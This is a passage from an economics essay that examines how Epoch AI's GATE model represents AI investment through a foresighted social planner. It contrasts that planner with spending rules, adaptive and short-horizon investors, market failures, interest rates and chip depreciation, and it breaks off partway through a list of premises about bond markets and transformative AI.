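The planner sacrifices less to fund the investment than its size suggests. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* announcement, much of the money would otherwise have gone to ordinary capital, not consumption. If all $25 trillion were diverted from ordinary capital, the world would end the year with 5.6% fewer factories, roads and machines than it would otherwise have had, but output would be only about 2% lower, or $2.2 trillion a year. The loss would grow if the planner kept diverting the money, but over a few years it would be small compared with a large and certain gain.

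### The assumptions behind the result

That certainty comes partly from how GATE represents technology. A given amount of effective compute always automates the same tasks, in the same order, and no new tasks appear for people to do. More spending therefore reliably brings full automation closer. Fradkin objects that developers might have enough compute but lack the right algorithm, or take years to find it. In that case, much of the $25 trillion would buy chips that go unused until developers find the algorithm.

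The shape of the automation curve also matters, and Epoch AI admits that it has only weak evidence for it. When Benzell and Fradkin changed the setting for when automation begins, which Fradkin says "no one has a clue about", the jump in growth moved only from 2027 to 2028. Benzell also complains that the permitted settings rule out a future without a takeoff. This is a more serious problem, because users cannot test the assumption that matters most.

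GATE also has only one investor, a planner who receives every benefit of automation, so it does not matter which company earns the profits or whether competitors copy its research. The planner also never pays for the same training run twice. Benzell would divide the model's training compute by five, because five leading laboratories are doing much of the same work. He concedes that this might mean a delay of only a year, because compute grows so quickly. The planner does not need to borrow either, and GATE contains no prices, wages or interest rates that could discourage an investor.

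Finally, the planner can move a quarter of world output into AI immediately. The surcharge for expanding quickly makes this expensive, but nothing limits how much the planner can spend. The planner doesn't have to raise money, win over shareholders or cancel other projects. At Davidson's growth rate of 22% a year, spending would take 22 years to grow from $200 billion to $25 trillion.

The value of automation makes a large total investment attractive, but it doesn't explain why the planner spends so much of the money in the first year. To invest that much so early, the planner must already know that the investment will succeed and be free to act on that knowledge immediately. A real investor with the same view of AI's eventual value might reasonably start with much less and wait for evidence.

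### Other models with optimizing investors

Recent models use the same principle, that investors balance costs against benefits at the margin, but give those investors different goals and less knowledge.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* avoids long-term forecasts by separating two decisions that an AI company makes. The company needs a view of the future to decide how much to spend on training, inference and research over time, but it can divide its research budget between compute and people based only on what each costs and contributes now. The paper uses this second decision to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers, based on AI companies' choices between 2014 and 2024. If companies shifted strongly toward compute when it became cheaper relative to researchers, the two must be good substitutes.

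*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models companies that maximize their own value instead of everyone's welfare. Investors require a return of 15% a year on AI capital, which loses 25% of its value each year. A company therefore keeps investing until the last dollar of capital is expected to earn 40 cents a year. AI productivity occasionally jumps, and companies know the probability of a jump in the following year but not whether one will happen.

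GATE calculates how much the planner should invest given a technology, while Wachter and Wachter work backward from investment to what companies must believe about the technology. The five largest American AI investors had about $620 billion of AI capital before the boom, and their capital spending for 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, comes to $2.45 trillion. Once the replacement of worn-out equipment is accounted for, this spending makes sense if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. That figure reflects what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong.

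Investment in their model is far lower than in GATE. In the most extreme scenario, with two more jumps in productivity by 2030, the companies' entire stock of AI capital reaches $12.8 trillion, about half of what GATE's planner invests in the first year. One reason is that in the basic version of the model, companies can fully adjust their capital every year, so they need to consider only what it will earn in the next one. They have no reason to build data centers now for full automation a decade later. In GATE, training accumulates, so spending today helps bring about full automation sooner.

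Optimizing models also differ on when to invest. In the climate-economy model of *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, the optimal share of output spent on AI first falls and later rises. Early investment is attractive because AI speeds up innovation, but this benefit fades as new ideas become harder to find. Automation raises the share later because its full effect on the economy takes decades to appear. GATE includes automation but assumes that AI does not speed up innovation outside chips and software, so its early peak in spending must instead come from the planner's rush to bring automation forward.

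In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a household chooses how much to save in an economy where AI needs both capital and data. Accumulating either alone produces only limited growth, but each makes the other more valuable. With both, the household has an optimal plan under which the economy becomes fully automated and output grows without limit by a finite date. GATE leaves out data. Epoch AI also holds productivity outside AI constant, partly because letting AI improve it could produce the same kind of runaway growth, which is hard to handle in a model that has to add up the value of all future consumption.

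## One small economy under both approaches

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model differ in so many details that it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their results comes from how they model investors. The effect of investors is easier to see in a much smaller economy. The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from neither model.

The economy produces 100 a year, and people consume whatever they don't spend on computing power. Once total spending on computing power reaches 40, output rises to 200 the following year and stays there. Computing power never wears out, spending beyond 40 doesn't raise output further, and nobody can borrow.

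### Forty at once or a little each year

A rule-follower spends 1 in the first year and 20% more each year after that. After n years the total is

total = 5 × (1.2ⁿ − 1)

This total is 39.6 after 12 years, just short of the target of 40, and 48.5 after 13, so output doubles in year 14. If spending grew at 40% a year, the total would pass 40 in year 9. At 10%, it would pass 40 in year 17.

The planner has logarithmic utility, meaning well-being is the natural logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. This is GATE's welfare formula with the curvature parameter set to 1. The planner discounts later years at 5% a year.

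If the planner spends all 40 in year one, consumption falls from 100 to 60, which lowers utility that year by ln(100/60) = 0.51. From year two on, consumption is 200 instead of 100, which raises utility by ln(200/100) = 0.69 every year. Discounted to year one, those gains total 0.69/0.05, or about 13.9.

Two instalments of 20 would be less painful, but output would double a year later:

| Plan | Utility given up | Utility gained | Net gain |
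|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in year one | 0.51 | 13.86 | 13.4 |
| 20 in each of the first two years | 0.44 | 13.20 | 12.8 |
| Spending rule, stopping after year 13 | 0.34 | 7.72 | 7.4 |

No other way of spreading the payments does better either. Losing the higher output in year two means a loss of 0.66 units, which is more than the entire sacrifice of 0.51, so the planner wouldn't wait a year even if compute were about to become free.

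The planner's choice is as good for people as an immediate, permanent 89% increase in everyone's consumption, while the rule is as good as a 42% increase. Under the rule, consumption never falls below 91, but output takes 12 years longer to double.

The planner spends 40% of output on compute before the compute has produced anything. The rule-follower spends 1% that year and may spend the most after the results have arrived. If the rule sets a share of output, as Davidson's does, and stays in force after year 13, spending jumps to 21 in year 14 because output has doubled. Spending in years 14 and 15 totals 47, almost as much as in the first 13 years combined, but brings no further benefit.

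### Taxes, delays and interest rates

The planner's choice depends on what the spending will earn, but in this economy only very bad news about the future would change it. A tax would have to take about 92% of the extra output, and return none of it to the planner, before two instalments became better than one payment. At about 98%, the planner would give up investing in compute. Without a tax, the planner would still pay everything in year one if output took 45 years to respond, or if the discount rate were 100%.

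The planner is much more sensitive to changes in conditions when the potential gain in output is smaller. If output would rise only to 103, the planner would still invest, but in instalments. It would not invest if the discount rate rose to 7%, a tax took 30% of the extra output, or that output arrived ten years later. The rule-follower would spend the same 48.5 in all these cases, and also if compute added nothing to output.

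This is relevant to the gap between GATE's $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 and the far smaller amount that companies spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation to slow AI adoption or governments to tax AI profits punitively. They also mention conformism and aversion to unknown odds. If the payoff were as large and certain as it is in GATE, taxes and delays would have to be extreme to explain the gap. It seems more likely that investors doubt that the payoff is that large or that achieving it takes that much spending.

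### The Lucas critique and the reply to it

The strongest theoretical objection to spending rules is the Lucas critique, which holds that people adjust when policy changes. Suppose the example's 20% growth in spending came from investors who expected compute to pay off eventually. Suppose also that in year five the government announces that it will take all the extra output. A modeler using the rule would still predict another 41 of spending over the next eight years, but the investors would stop spending.

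Lucas's own example was a tax credit for buying equipment. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected them to be permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. In his calculation, a credit that was typically unavailable for five years and then available for one would raise the amount of equipment firms wanted by about 4.5 times the standard estimate.

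Many economists responded by building models of investors who optimize. These models often use an Euler equation, the condition that a firm cannot gain by moving a dollar of investment from one year to the next. If the equation describes how firms decide, its parameters should stay the same when policy changes. In *The Lucas critique revisited*, Oliner, Rudebusch and Sichel (1996) estimated a standard version over different historical periods and found that the parameters shifted considerably. Oliner, Rudebusch and Sichel (1995) also found that traditional investment models forecast better than two Euler equations did. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found a similar result for monetary policy, where some forward-looking models appeared less stable than backward-looking ones that also fit the data better.

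These results show that adding optimization to a model doesn't make it reliable, and perfect foresight is an especially demanding kind of optimization. They don't refute Lucas, since a rule can forecast well for years simply because nothing important changes.

Companies also respond less to interest rates than an optimizer would. In *Presidential Address*, a survey of chief financial officers, Graham (2022) reports that companies barely changed their hurdle rates (the minimum returns they require from new projects) over 35 years in which market interest rates fell substantially. Companies also set hurdle rates far above their cost of capital. A rule that ignores interest rates may therefore be more realistic than it looks, at least for moderate changes in those rates.

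### Learning from past results

Modelers have several options between a fixed rule and perfect foresight. An old one is adaptive expectations, in which investors form a forecast and then correct it by part of their latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (actual result − old forecast)

To code this, a modeler needs a starting forecast, a speed of correction (0.2 here) and a link from the forecast to spending. Suppose investors in the example spend a tenth of the yearly gain they expect from compute. If they correctly expect 100, they spend 10 in the first year. Output doesn't change, so they lower their forecast to 80 and spend 8. Yearly spending keeps falling, but the total passes 40 in year 8, five years earlier than under the rule.

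If investors start with a forecast of 75, the economy never doubles its output, because their spending shrinks so quickly that the total can't exceed 37.5. A slightly higher initial forecast is enough for output to double. Even then, investors mistime their spending, which rises from 1.7 in year 9 to 3.3 in year 10, when more compute is useless.

Adaptive investors are less likely to keep spending in this example because compute earns nothing until the total reaches 40. AI companies earn revenue along the way, which would help keep such investors spending. Davidson's wake-up is a simple version of the same idea, since his investors increase their spending faster once AI can do enough tasks. In the uncertainty option described in *GATE*, the planner also learns, revising its beliefs about automation as results come in, but it still optimizes given those beliefs.

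There is good evidence that managers' forecasts affect what they spend. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) used quarterly surveys in which CFOs of American companies predicted the companies' earnings and capital spending for the next 12 months. When expected earnings growth was one percentage point higher, planned investment growth was about 0.6 points higher. The relationship held after controls for stock market valuations and several other standard explanations of investment, and actual spending followed the plans closely.

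Gennaioli and colleagues could predict the CFOs' forecast errors from already public information, such as past profits, that rational forecasters would have used. Some of the evidence suggests that CFOs extrapolate, or expect recent trends to continue. In the example, extrapolators would expect nothing from compute during the years of flat output, then expect further growth just after the only jump.

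### Planning a few years at a time

Another option is to keep the optimization but shorten the planning horizon. Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, calls the usual assumption of complete plans over an infinite future "plainly heroic". He bases his alternative on programs that play chess and Go. These programs search a limited number of moves ahead, score each position they could reach using what they learned from earlier games, and make the first move of the best sequence. They search again on the next turn.

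An economic model can do the same. Each year, it finds the best plan for the next few years, carries out only the first year, and plans again from the new situation. The modeler must also choose a value for what the investor owns at the end of the plan.

In the example, a planner who considers only the current year never buys compute. One who also considers the next year spends all 40 on it immediately, even when placing no value on anything later, because the gain of 0.66 in year two exceeds the loss of 0.51. So a short horizon doesn't necessarily prevent an investment surge if the payoff is large and quick.

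Construction delays change this. If output doubled only in year four, a planner looking two years past the current one would see the cost and none of the benefit. The decision to invest would then depend entirely on the value placed on compute at the end of the plan. In Woodford's model, people learn such values from experience, but in an economy that has always produced 100, they would conclude that compute is worthless. The planner would never invest, even though a planner with a long view would still want to pay everything in year one. This is a serious limitation for modeling AI, because nobody has experience of full automation.

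The term "myopic" can be confusing here because *GATE* uses it for an optional planner who undervalues the wider benefits of research but can still see the distant future.

The CFOs in Graham's survey consider their plans reliable for only two years, and that horizon has become shorter. Many companies also judge projects by how quickly they earn back the money invested, although textbooks have long criticized this method for ignoring later profits. Graham suggests that managers may be satisficing, which means settling for a choice that works well enough because finding the best one is too difficult. Companies still make long-term investments, but they base them on forecasts they trust less.

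Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2020), in *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, estimated even shorter horizons from US data for 1966 to 2007. In their average estimates, about 50% of households and firms plan only for the current quarter, about 25% plan for two quarters, and few look beyond two years. Their model fit the data better than standard versions with rational expectations.

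Those numbers are weak evidence about data centers, however, because Gust and colleagues used output growth, inflation and interest rates, and no data on investment projects. A version in which everyone had the same one-period horizon fit slightly better still, so the data provide little evidence of how horizons vary between people.

### Mixed populations of investors

A model can also include several kinds of investor. The program gives each group a share of income and its own way of choosing how much to spend, adds up their spending each year and checks whether the total has reached 40.

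Suppose some people in the example optimize and the rest follow the 20% rule, scaled to their share of income. Each group receives its share of any extra output. The optimizers know what the rule-followers will spend, cannot borrow, and choose when to make up the difference:

| Optimizers' share of income | Total passes 40 in | What the optimizers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Year 1 | 40 |
| 50% | Year 1 | 39.5, or 79% of their income that year |
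| 25% | Year 3 | 37.3, or half of their income for three years |
| 10% | Year 12 | 4.4, mostly in the last few years |
| 0% | Year 13 | Nothing |

Optimizers with half of the income produce the same surge as a planner who controls everything, but those with a tenth mostly wait for the others, so the result is far from an average of the two approaches. The optimizers with a tenth know just as much about the future, but an early surge would cost them almost everything they earn for years. Access to other people's money would therefore matter a great deal.

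*The Coherence Side of Rationality* (Giustinelli and Rossi, 2025) compared CFOs' forecasts from 2001 to 2018 with five rules of thumb taught in business schools. More than 80% of the CFOs gave forecasts close to what one of the rules would produce. Of these, 41% were closest to a rule that makes each item, including capital spending, grow at the same rate as sales. Another 6% were closest to a rule that projects each item's past growth forward. The CFOs weren't asked how they made their forecasts, so some may have reached similar numbers in other ways.

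CFOs whose forecasts matched these two rules tended to plan too little capital spending. Giustinelli and Rossi point out that a growing company must also replace old equipment, so its capital spending usually needs to grow faster than its sales. Optimism and overconfidence were associated with higher investment.

Tying compute spending to sales would work badly in the example. Output stays at 100, so spending would stay at 1 a year and reaching the target would take 40 years. At a company whose sales are doubling every year, the same rule would double capital spending every year. CFOs usually start from a target for next year's sales, so spending under this rule partly reflects expected growth. Rapid growth in AI spending therefore doesn't prove that investors have calculated the value of full automation.

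## Private investors and the social planner

A private investor might spend far less on full automation than GATE's planner, even if they knew exactly what it would be worth, because they would count only the gains they expected to collect, while the planner counts everyone's. Under some conditions this difference disappears, and the planner's choices are also a forecast of what private companies would do.

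### When a market matches the planner

Those conditions come from the first welfare theorem, which describes when markets use resources efficiently. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade everything that matters to them, including loans and insurance against future events. Firms must be too small to influence prices. Nobody's choices can help or harm others without a payment, which rules out pollution and research that rivals can copy for free.

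GATE's households are all alike, so a market that met these conditions would produce the same outcome as the planner's plan. The chips in the earlier calculation had to provide about 54 cents of benefits per dollar within a year to be worth buying. In a competitive market, their owner could rent them out for exactly what they added to output, so the owner would collect the full 54 cents and stop buying chips at the same point as the planner. An owner who could collect only half of the benefits would need the chips to provide $1.08 per dollar, and would stop much sooner.

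The economist Ben Golub wrote in a review of GATE, published by Epoch AI, that the planner's solution is the same as the market's if markets are sufficiently complete, except for the side effects of research. Good enough markets for intellectual property could in principle remove that exception.

The theorem fits AI development poorly, however, because it assumes that firms have no power over prices, and AI developers need some to stay in business. Training a model is expensive, while copying it costs almost nothing. If competition pushed the price of using a model down to the cost of running it, developers would not earn back the cost of training.

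The failures also push in different directions. Suppose that a developer can spend $1 billion on a better model, with these illustrative results:

| Effect of the new model | Developer counts | Planner counts |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from new customers | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Profit taken from rivals | $0.5 billion | 0 |
| Benefit to users beyond what they pay | 0 | $0.6 billion |
| Value of techniques that rivals copy | 0 | $0.2 billion |
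| Harm to the public | 0 | −$0.1 billion |
| Total | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

The developer and the planner would both approve the project at its original cost. If it cost $1.3 billion, only the planner would approve it. If it kept its original cost but the harm were $0.6 billion, the developer would still go ahead, but the planner would reject it.

### Benefits that developers don't collect

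Users appear to get much more from AI than they pay for. Economists measure this with consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and its price. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. Four leading providers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

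Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) updated the estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They used online experiments to measure how much money American adults would want for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by 12 months and 115 million users, the later figure gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

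A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of that total. The median user valued chatbots at only $11.40, and if everyone did, the surplus would be about $16 billion. The comparison with revenue is also rough, because businesses pay for AI too and the experiments covered only consumers. Taken at face value, the 2024 figures imply that developers collected about 7% of the value before costs. Their share has probably risen since, because revenue at the largest developers has been at least tripling every year, much faster than the estimated surplus has grown.

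Rivals also benefit, and they catch up quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by about 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the share it lost.

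The developer keeps some of what it learned, since it can use the same data and methods in its next model. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's technical lead over its main rivals also shrinks by 40% to 50% a year. Some of that decline must come from the rivals' own research, so the estimate doesn't directly measure copying. In GATE, software efficiency never falls and past training never loses its value. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, which keeps the knowledge when a new company takes the lead, but it poorly describes what the company that paid for the research can expect to earn.

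### Market power

A company with few competitors can raise its profits by charging more and selling less. The median gross margin in the data that Zhang and colleagues use is 73%, so the price is about 3.7 times the direct cost of providing the service. Customers who would pay more than the cost but less than the price go without. In the textbook case of a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist sells half as much as a competitive industry would.

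Lower sales mean less inference and fewer chips. But the same margin pays for training, so market power could reduce one kind of AI investment while supporting another. GATE can't represent these effects because it leaves out market power. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that this omission may make the model's digital workforce grow too quickly. A company might also delay releasing a new capability to protect its existing products. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, developers that formed a cartel released models less often than competing developers, and a planner released them more often than either.

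### Races for a dominant position

Competition can also lead companies to spend too much. Suppose several companies compete for a position worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Two companies would each spend $25 billion. Five would each spend $16 billion, or $80 billion in total. A planner would consider all of this money wasted if it only determined who won, but some of it worthwhile if it also brought useful technology sooner. A race also gives companies a reason to invest before they know whether the technology will work.

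Zhang and colleagues tested whether this effect is large enough to cause overinvestment. They compared the profit that a better model takes from rivals, which economists call business stealing, with the benefit to users that its developer does not collect. Under their standard assumptions about pricing, the ratio depends only on market shares:

business stealing / uncollected benefit = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

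Here s is the developer's own share of the market and s₀ is the share of alternatives outside the competition between leading developers, such as free versions and small models. With s at 27% and s₀ at 19%, the ratio is 0.74. For every dollar of benefit that a developer fails to collect, it takes 74 cents from its rivals. The two errors largely cancel, and the planner values a small improvement in a model only 17% more than the developer does.

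That gap is much smaller than the consumer surplus figures suggest, but it measures something different. Consumer surplus includes the value of having any chatbot at all, while an investor needs to know how much value a slightly better model would add when good ones already exist.

The ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89 across the estimates that Zhang and colleagues consider most plausible. Because it stays below one, they conclude that the race produces too little investment. This is useful evidence about ordinary competition for customers but weaker evidence about a race to full automation, because the main calculation assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response, and OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily. A company that expects the winner to dominate the world economy also has a reason to overspend that would not appear in these sales figures.

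Competition may also push the companies that buy AI to automate more than is good for them as a group. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces workers keeps the savings on wages, but other firms bear part of the loss of those workers' spending. In a numerical example, competing firms choose an automation rate of 0.44, while 0.26 would maximize their combined profits. A planner who also gave weight to workers' incomes would choose 0.04. If real firms behave this way, they will buy more AI than a planner would want, and developers will build more data centers to serve them.

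### Harms that nobody pays for

Golub lists possible harms from AI research, including loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. Companies don't bear the full harm themselves, so they have too little reason to avoid it. He therefore doubts the usual presumption that markets provide too little research, and thinks that slowing AI development might be good for society. Potlogea and Ho partly agree, saying that people should weigh GATE's case for more AI investment against the harms.

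A market can encourage some spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider whose safety work protects all the firms that use its product, so the work is worth more when the provider has more clients. The clients respond by spending less on safety themselves, and sometimes they spend nothing, but their cuts never reduce total safety investment. People who buy nothing from the provider or its clients have no comparable way to pay for protection.

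### GATE's research wedge

Of all these problems, GATE has a setting for only one, the benefits of research that investors don't collect. Epoch AI calls it the R&D wedge. With it switched on, the planner expects the efficiency of chips to grow at the rate

g = θ × H^(−φ) × (R / ξ)^λ

R is the annual research budget, H is the current efficiency of chips, and ξ is the wedge. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research, φ determines how much harder progress becomes as chips improve, and λ determines how strongly progress responds to the budget. An equivalent formula applies to software. The wedge is 8 by default, and users can set it anywhere from 2 to 20. At the default, the planner expects $8 billion of research to achieve what $1 billion would achieve without the wedge.

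The formula printed in *GATE* for the effect of an additional dollar of research mistakenly omits a division by ξ. Without that division, a wedge of 10 would make additional research look about seven times more productive, the opposite of what Epoch AI intends.

The paper describes a planner who underestimates how productive research will be, makes a complete plan on that basis, and follows it without learning from the results. Epoch AI's documentation gives a different account, in which the wedge also reduces what research actually achieves. Epoch AI therefore calls the setting conservative.

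Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and found that the model's AI investment in 2025 barely changed from its default of $25 trillion. They concluded that uncollected benefits probably didn't fully explain the gap between the model and reality.

That conclusion is too strong, because the wedge affects only research. The planner still expects to receive the full benefit of every chip, and Epoch AI's *GATE* announcement describes the early spending as going mainly to chip factories and data centers. Slower research may even make it more attractive to buy chips now, since there is less to gain by waiting for better ones.

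The wedge also has less effect than its size suggests. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14, so a wedge of ten, which divides the research budget by ten, reduces expected progress by only 28%. With everything else unchanged, the planner would cut research spending by about 31%, whereas an investor who expected to collect a tenth of the benefits would cut it by 93%. A user would have to set the wedge to about 14 million to make research look 90% less productive.

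A similar reduction applied to all AI investment would have a large effect. In the earlier example, bringing full automation forward by ten years justified spending up to $31 trillion a year for a decade. An investor who expected to collect 10% of the gain could justify $3.1 trillion a year, and one who expected 1% could justify $310 billion. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. Uncollected benefits could therefore explain much more of the gap than the wedge result suggests. But doubts about the technology would also reduce spending, so the comparison doesn't show that investors expect to collect only 1%.

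### Golub's review and the case for a planner

Golub calls the planner's solution a "totally reasonable place to start", but he wants GATE to include the taxes, subsidies and other incentives that make market outcomes differ from it. Governments might, for example, subsidize technology that makes workers more productive relative to AI. He also suggests modeling markets in which the winner takes nearly everything, since the hope of a monopoly works like a subsidy for early research. He thinks these additions would be easy to make and could greatly change how soon automation arrives.

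One way to add them would be to change the planner's stopping point for each kind of spending:

m × benefit to society = (1 + t) × cost

Here m is the private value of the last dollar of investment divided by its value to society, and t is the tax rate, which is negative for a subsidy. Benefits that investors don't collect make m less than one, while races and harms that investors don't pay for raise it. For improvements to AI models, the 17% gap that Zhang and colleagues estimate corresponds to an m of about 0.85, and a 15% subsidy would correct it. If m were above one, the government would need a tax instead.

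Epoch AI started with a planner mainly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the important markets will work. Modeling competing companies would require assumptions about how many there are, how quickly they copy each other and how they respond to a rival's new data center. Using a planner also makes the model simpler to understand and solve, and provides a benchmark for what an economy could achieve with few market failures. The planner model may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive. Epoch AI plans to explore models of competing companies later.

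These are good reasons to use a planner as a benchmark, but not to treat its spending as a forecast. Adjusting the planner's total spending wouldn't be enough to make it one, because markets can also allocate money inefficiently. In a simplified version of the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, total capital is fixed, but the planner still divides it among tasks differently from the market. It puts more capital into tasks with little data when tasks complement each other, and into tasks with the most data when they are close substitutes.

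## Interest rates and the wish to smooth consumption

Even an investor who collected every benefit of AI would have a reason to limit investment. If AI is going to make people much richer, an extra dollar helps them more now, while they are poorer, than it will later. People therefore want to spread their consumption more evenly over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. In GATE, this wish raises the return that the planner requires from every investment. In a market economy, it would raise interest rates, which would discourage investment even by companies that care only about profit.

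### The Ramsey rule

Suppose the planner takes a dollar out of consumption this year, invests it at a return of r, and lets people consume the proceeds next year. The dollar given up was worth c^(−η), where c is consumption per person and η is the curvature parameter. Each dollar that comes back is worth less, both because the planner discounts next year at the rate β and because people will by then consume 1 + g times as much. Moving the dollar makes no difference to welfare when

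c^(−η) = (1 + r) × [c × (1 + g)]^(−η) / (1 + β)

Canceling c^(−η) and rearranging gives 1 + r = (1 + β) × (1 + g)^η. When rates are small or compound continuously, this simplifies to

r = β + η × g

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey. Population growth cancels out of the rule because it lowers GATE's effective discount rate by the same rate at which it increases the number of people who share the proceeds.

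With GATE's defaults of 5% for β and 1.45 for η, the planner requires a return of about 9% a year when consumption per person grows at 3% a year, and 34% when it grows at 20%.

The rule uses the growth rate of consumption, not output, so a planner who cuts consumption to pay for data centers raises the required return further. In the small economy that spends 40 of its 100 on compute and then produces 200, consumption jumps from 60 to 200 in a year. Even with η at 1, the required return for that year is 250%. The planner still invests, because spending 40 once adds 100 to output every year.

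Nobody pays interest in GATE, so r is only the minimum return the planner will accept. In a market, households that foresaw the same boom would try to save less and borrow more. The world has nobody to borrow from, so the interest rate would rise until people were content to consume what was available.

### What a year's use of a chip costs

The 54 cents of benefits that a dollar's worth of GATE's chips must provide in a year is an example of what economists call the user cost, which adds wear and falling prices to interest:

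user cost = r + δ + (1 − δ) × p

Here δ is the fraction of chips that wear out in a year and p is the yearly fall in the price of new chips with the same computing power. In GATE, p starts at about 22%. Ordinary capital has no such price decline in the model. In cents per dollar of equipment, the cost for a year is:

| Part of the cost | Chips, 3% growth | Chips, 20% growth | Ordinary capital, 3% growth | Ordinary capital, 20% growth |
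|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 9 | 34 | 9 | 34 |
| Wear | 30 | 30 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cheaper replacements | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 79 | 15.5 | 40.5 |

The higher interest rate raises the cost of using chips by 46% and the cost of using ordinary capital by 161%. The increase is smaller for chips because they lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of their cost, at least at normal rates.

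In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of AI capital that companies want is proportional to the user cost raised to the power of −1.5, so a 46% increase in the user cost would reduce that amount by 43%. But a jump in productivity of the size they infer from recent investment would raise it 2.7-fold. With both changes, companies would still want about 50% more AI capital than before.

Interest rates affect training more than this suggests, because some of its benefits come much later. A dollar of benefits ten years away is worth 42 cents today at a required return of 9%, but only 5 cents at 34%. So if growth were already at 20%, the planner would have much less reason to pay for training that would not automate new tasks until a decade later.

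### How fast AI capital loses value

Epoch AI's 30% for wear comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its 18,688 graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, according to the study that *GATE* cites. That implies a failure rate of about 36% a year rather than 30%, which would raise the user cost at normal growth from 54 to 59 cents. But the replacements Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted longer. If today's chips failed at only 10% a year, the user cost would be 38 cents.

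*GATE* describes the 30% as covering both failures and obsolescence, but the calculation uses only failures. Including obsolescence would count it twice, because the model already accounts for it by making new chips cheaper.

The figure to compare with other estimates is therefore economic depreciation, the fall in an asset's value from all causes. For GATE's chips, this is about 45% a year:

| Asset | Loss of value per year | Basis |
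|---|---|---|
| Chips in GATE, wear only | 30% | Failures in Titan |
| Chips in GATE, all causes | 45% | Failures and cheaper new chips |
| AI capital in Wachter and Wachter | 25% | Four-year useful life |
| Servers in company accounts | 17–20% of purchase price | Five- to six-year life |
| Software in US national accounts | 33–55% | Three- to five-year life |
| A leading AI model | 96% | Share of marketplace revenue |

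Zhang and colleagues give the accounting lives, the official software rates, and their own estimate for AI models. Economists normally infer depreciation from what used assets sell or rent for, but none of the hardware figures in the table is based on such prices. Investors are also publicly disputing the five or six years over which companies write off their AI chips.

The 96% figure is a poor guide to chips, because an owner can load a newer model onto an old chip. It also refers to a model's share of a fast-growing market. Zhang and colleagues studied the marketplace OpenRouter, which grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year. The median leading model still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than at the start.

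GATE's depreciation rate is higher than the other hardware figures, so it doesn't explain why the model's planner invests so much. With a 25% rate covering all causes of depreciation, each dollar of chips would need to provide only 34 cents of benefits a year at normal growth, and buying chips early would be even more attractive.

### How much smoothing slows the surge

A higher η makes the planner more reluctant to impose lean years. In the 100-to-200 example, with equal instalments and the same 5% discount rate, the planner's best choice changes as follows:

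| η | Best number of yearly instalments | Share of output spent each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 1.45 | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 1, but almost indifferent to 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 6 | 3 | 13% |

At an η of 3, paying the full cost in year one instead of splitting it reduces well-being that year by 0.608 units, but output doubles a year earlier, which adds 0.625 units, so the planner pays all at once. At 4, the first-year loss exceeds the gain, and the planner pays in two instalments. At 6, the highest value that GATE allows, the planner takes three years, while the investor who follows the 20% spending rule takes 13.

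Those high values are well above the average estimate. The 1.45 in *GATE* draws on a survey of 2,735 published estimates of how readily people shift consumption between years. The average for the United States corresponds to an η of about 1.7.

The earlier calculation gives a similar result. Under GATE's welfare formula, spending about $18 trillion a year for ten years was justified if it brought full automation forward by a decade. Raising η to 3 reduces this to $12 trillion a year, and raising it to 6 reduces it to $7 trillion. Even the lowest figure is about 18 times the $381 billion that the five largest American AI investors spent in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's count. Smoothing consumption can spread a surge in investment over several years, but it can't explain most of the gap between spending in GATE and actual spending.

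### Whether bond markets expect transformative AI

If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, the same reasoning implies that interest rates should already be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online forum post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Their argument has five premises:

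1. People who expect transformative AI expect to become much richer or to die.
2. Either expectation gives them less reason to save.
3. When people save less, real interest rates rise on loans that extend past the expected date. (A real rate is the rate after inflation.)
4. Bond prices reflect what well-informed investors expect.
5. Long-term real interest rates are not unusually high.

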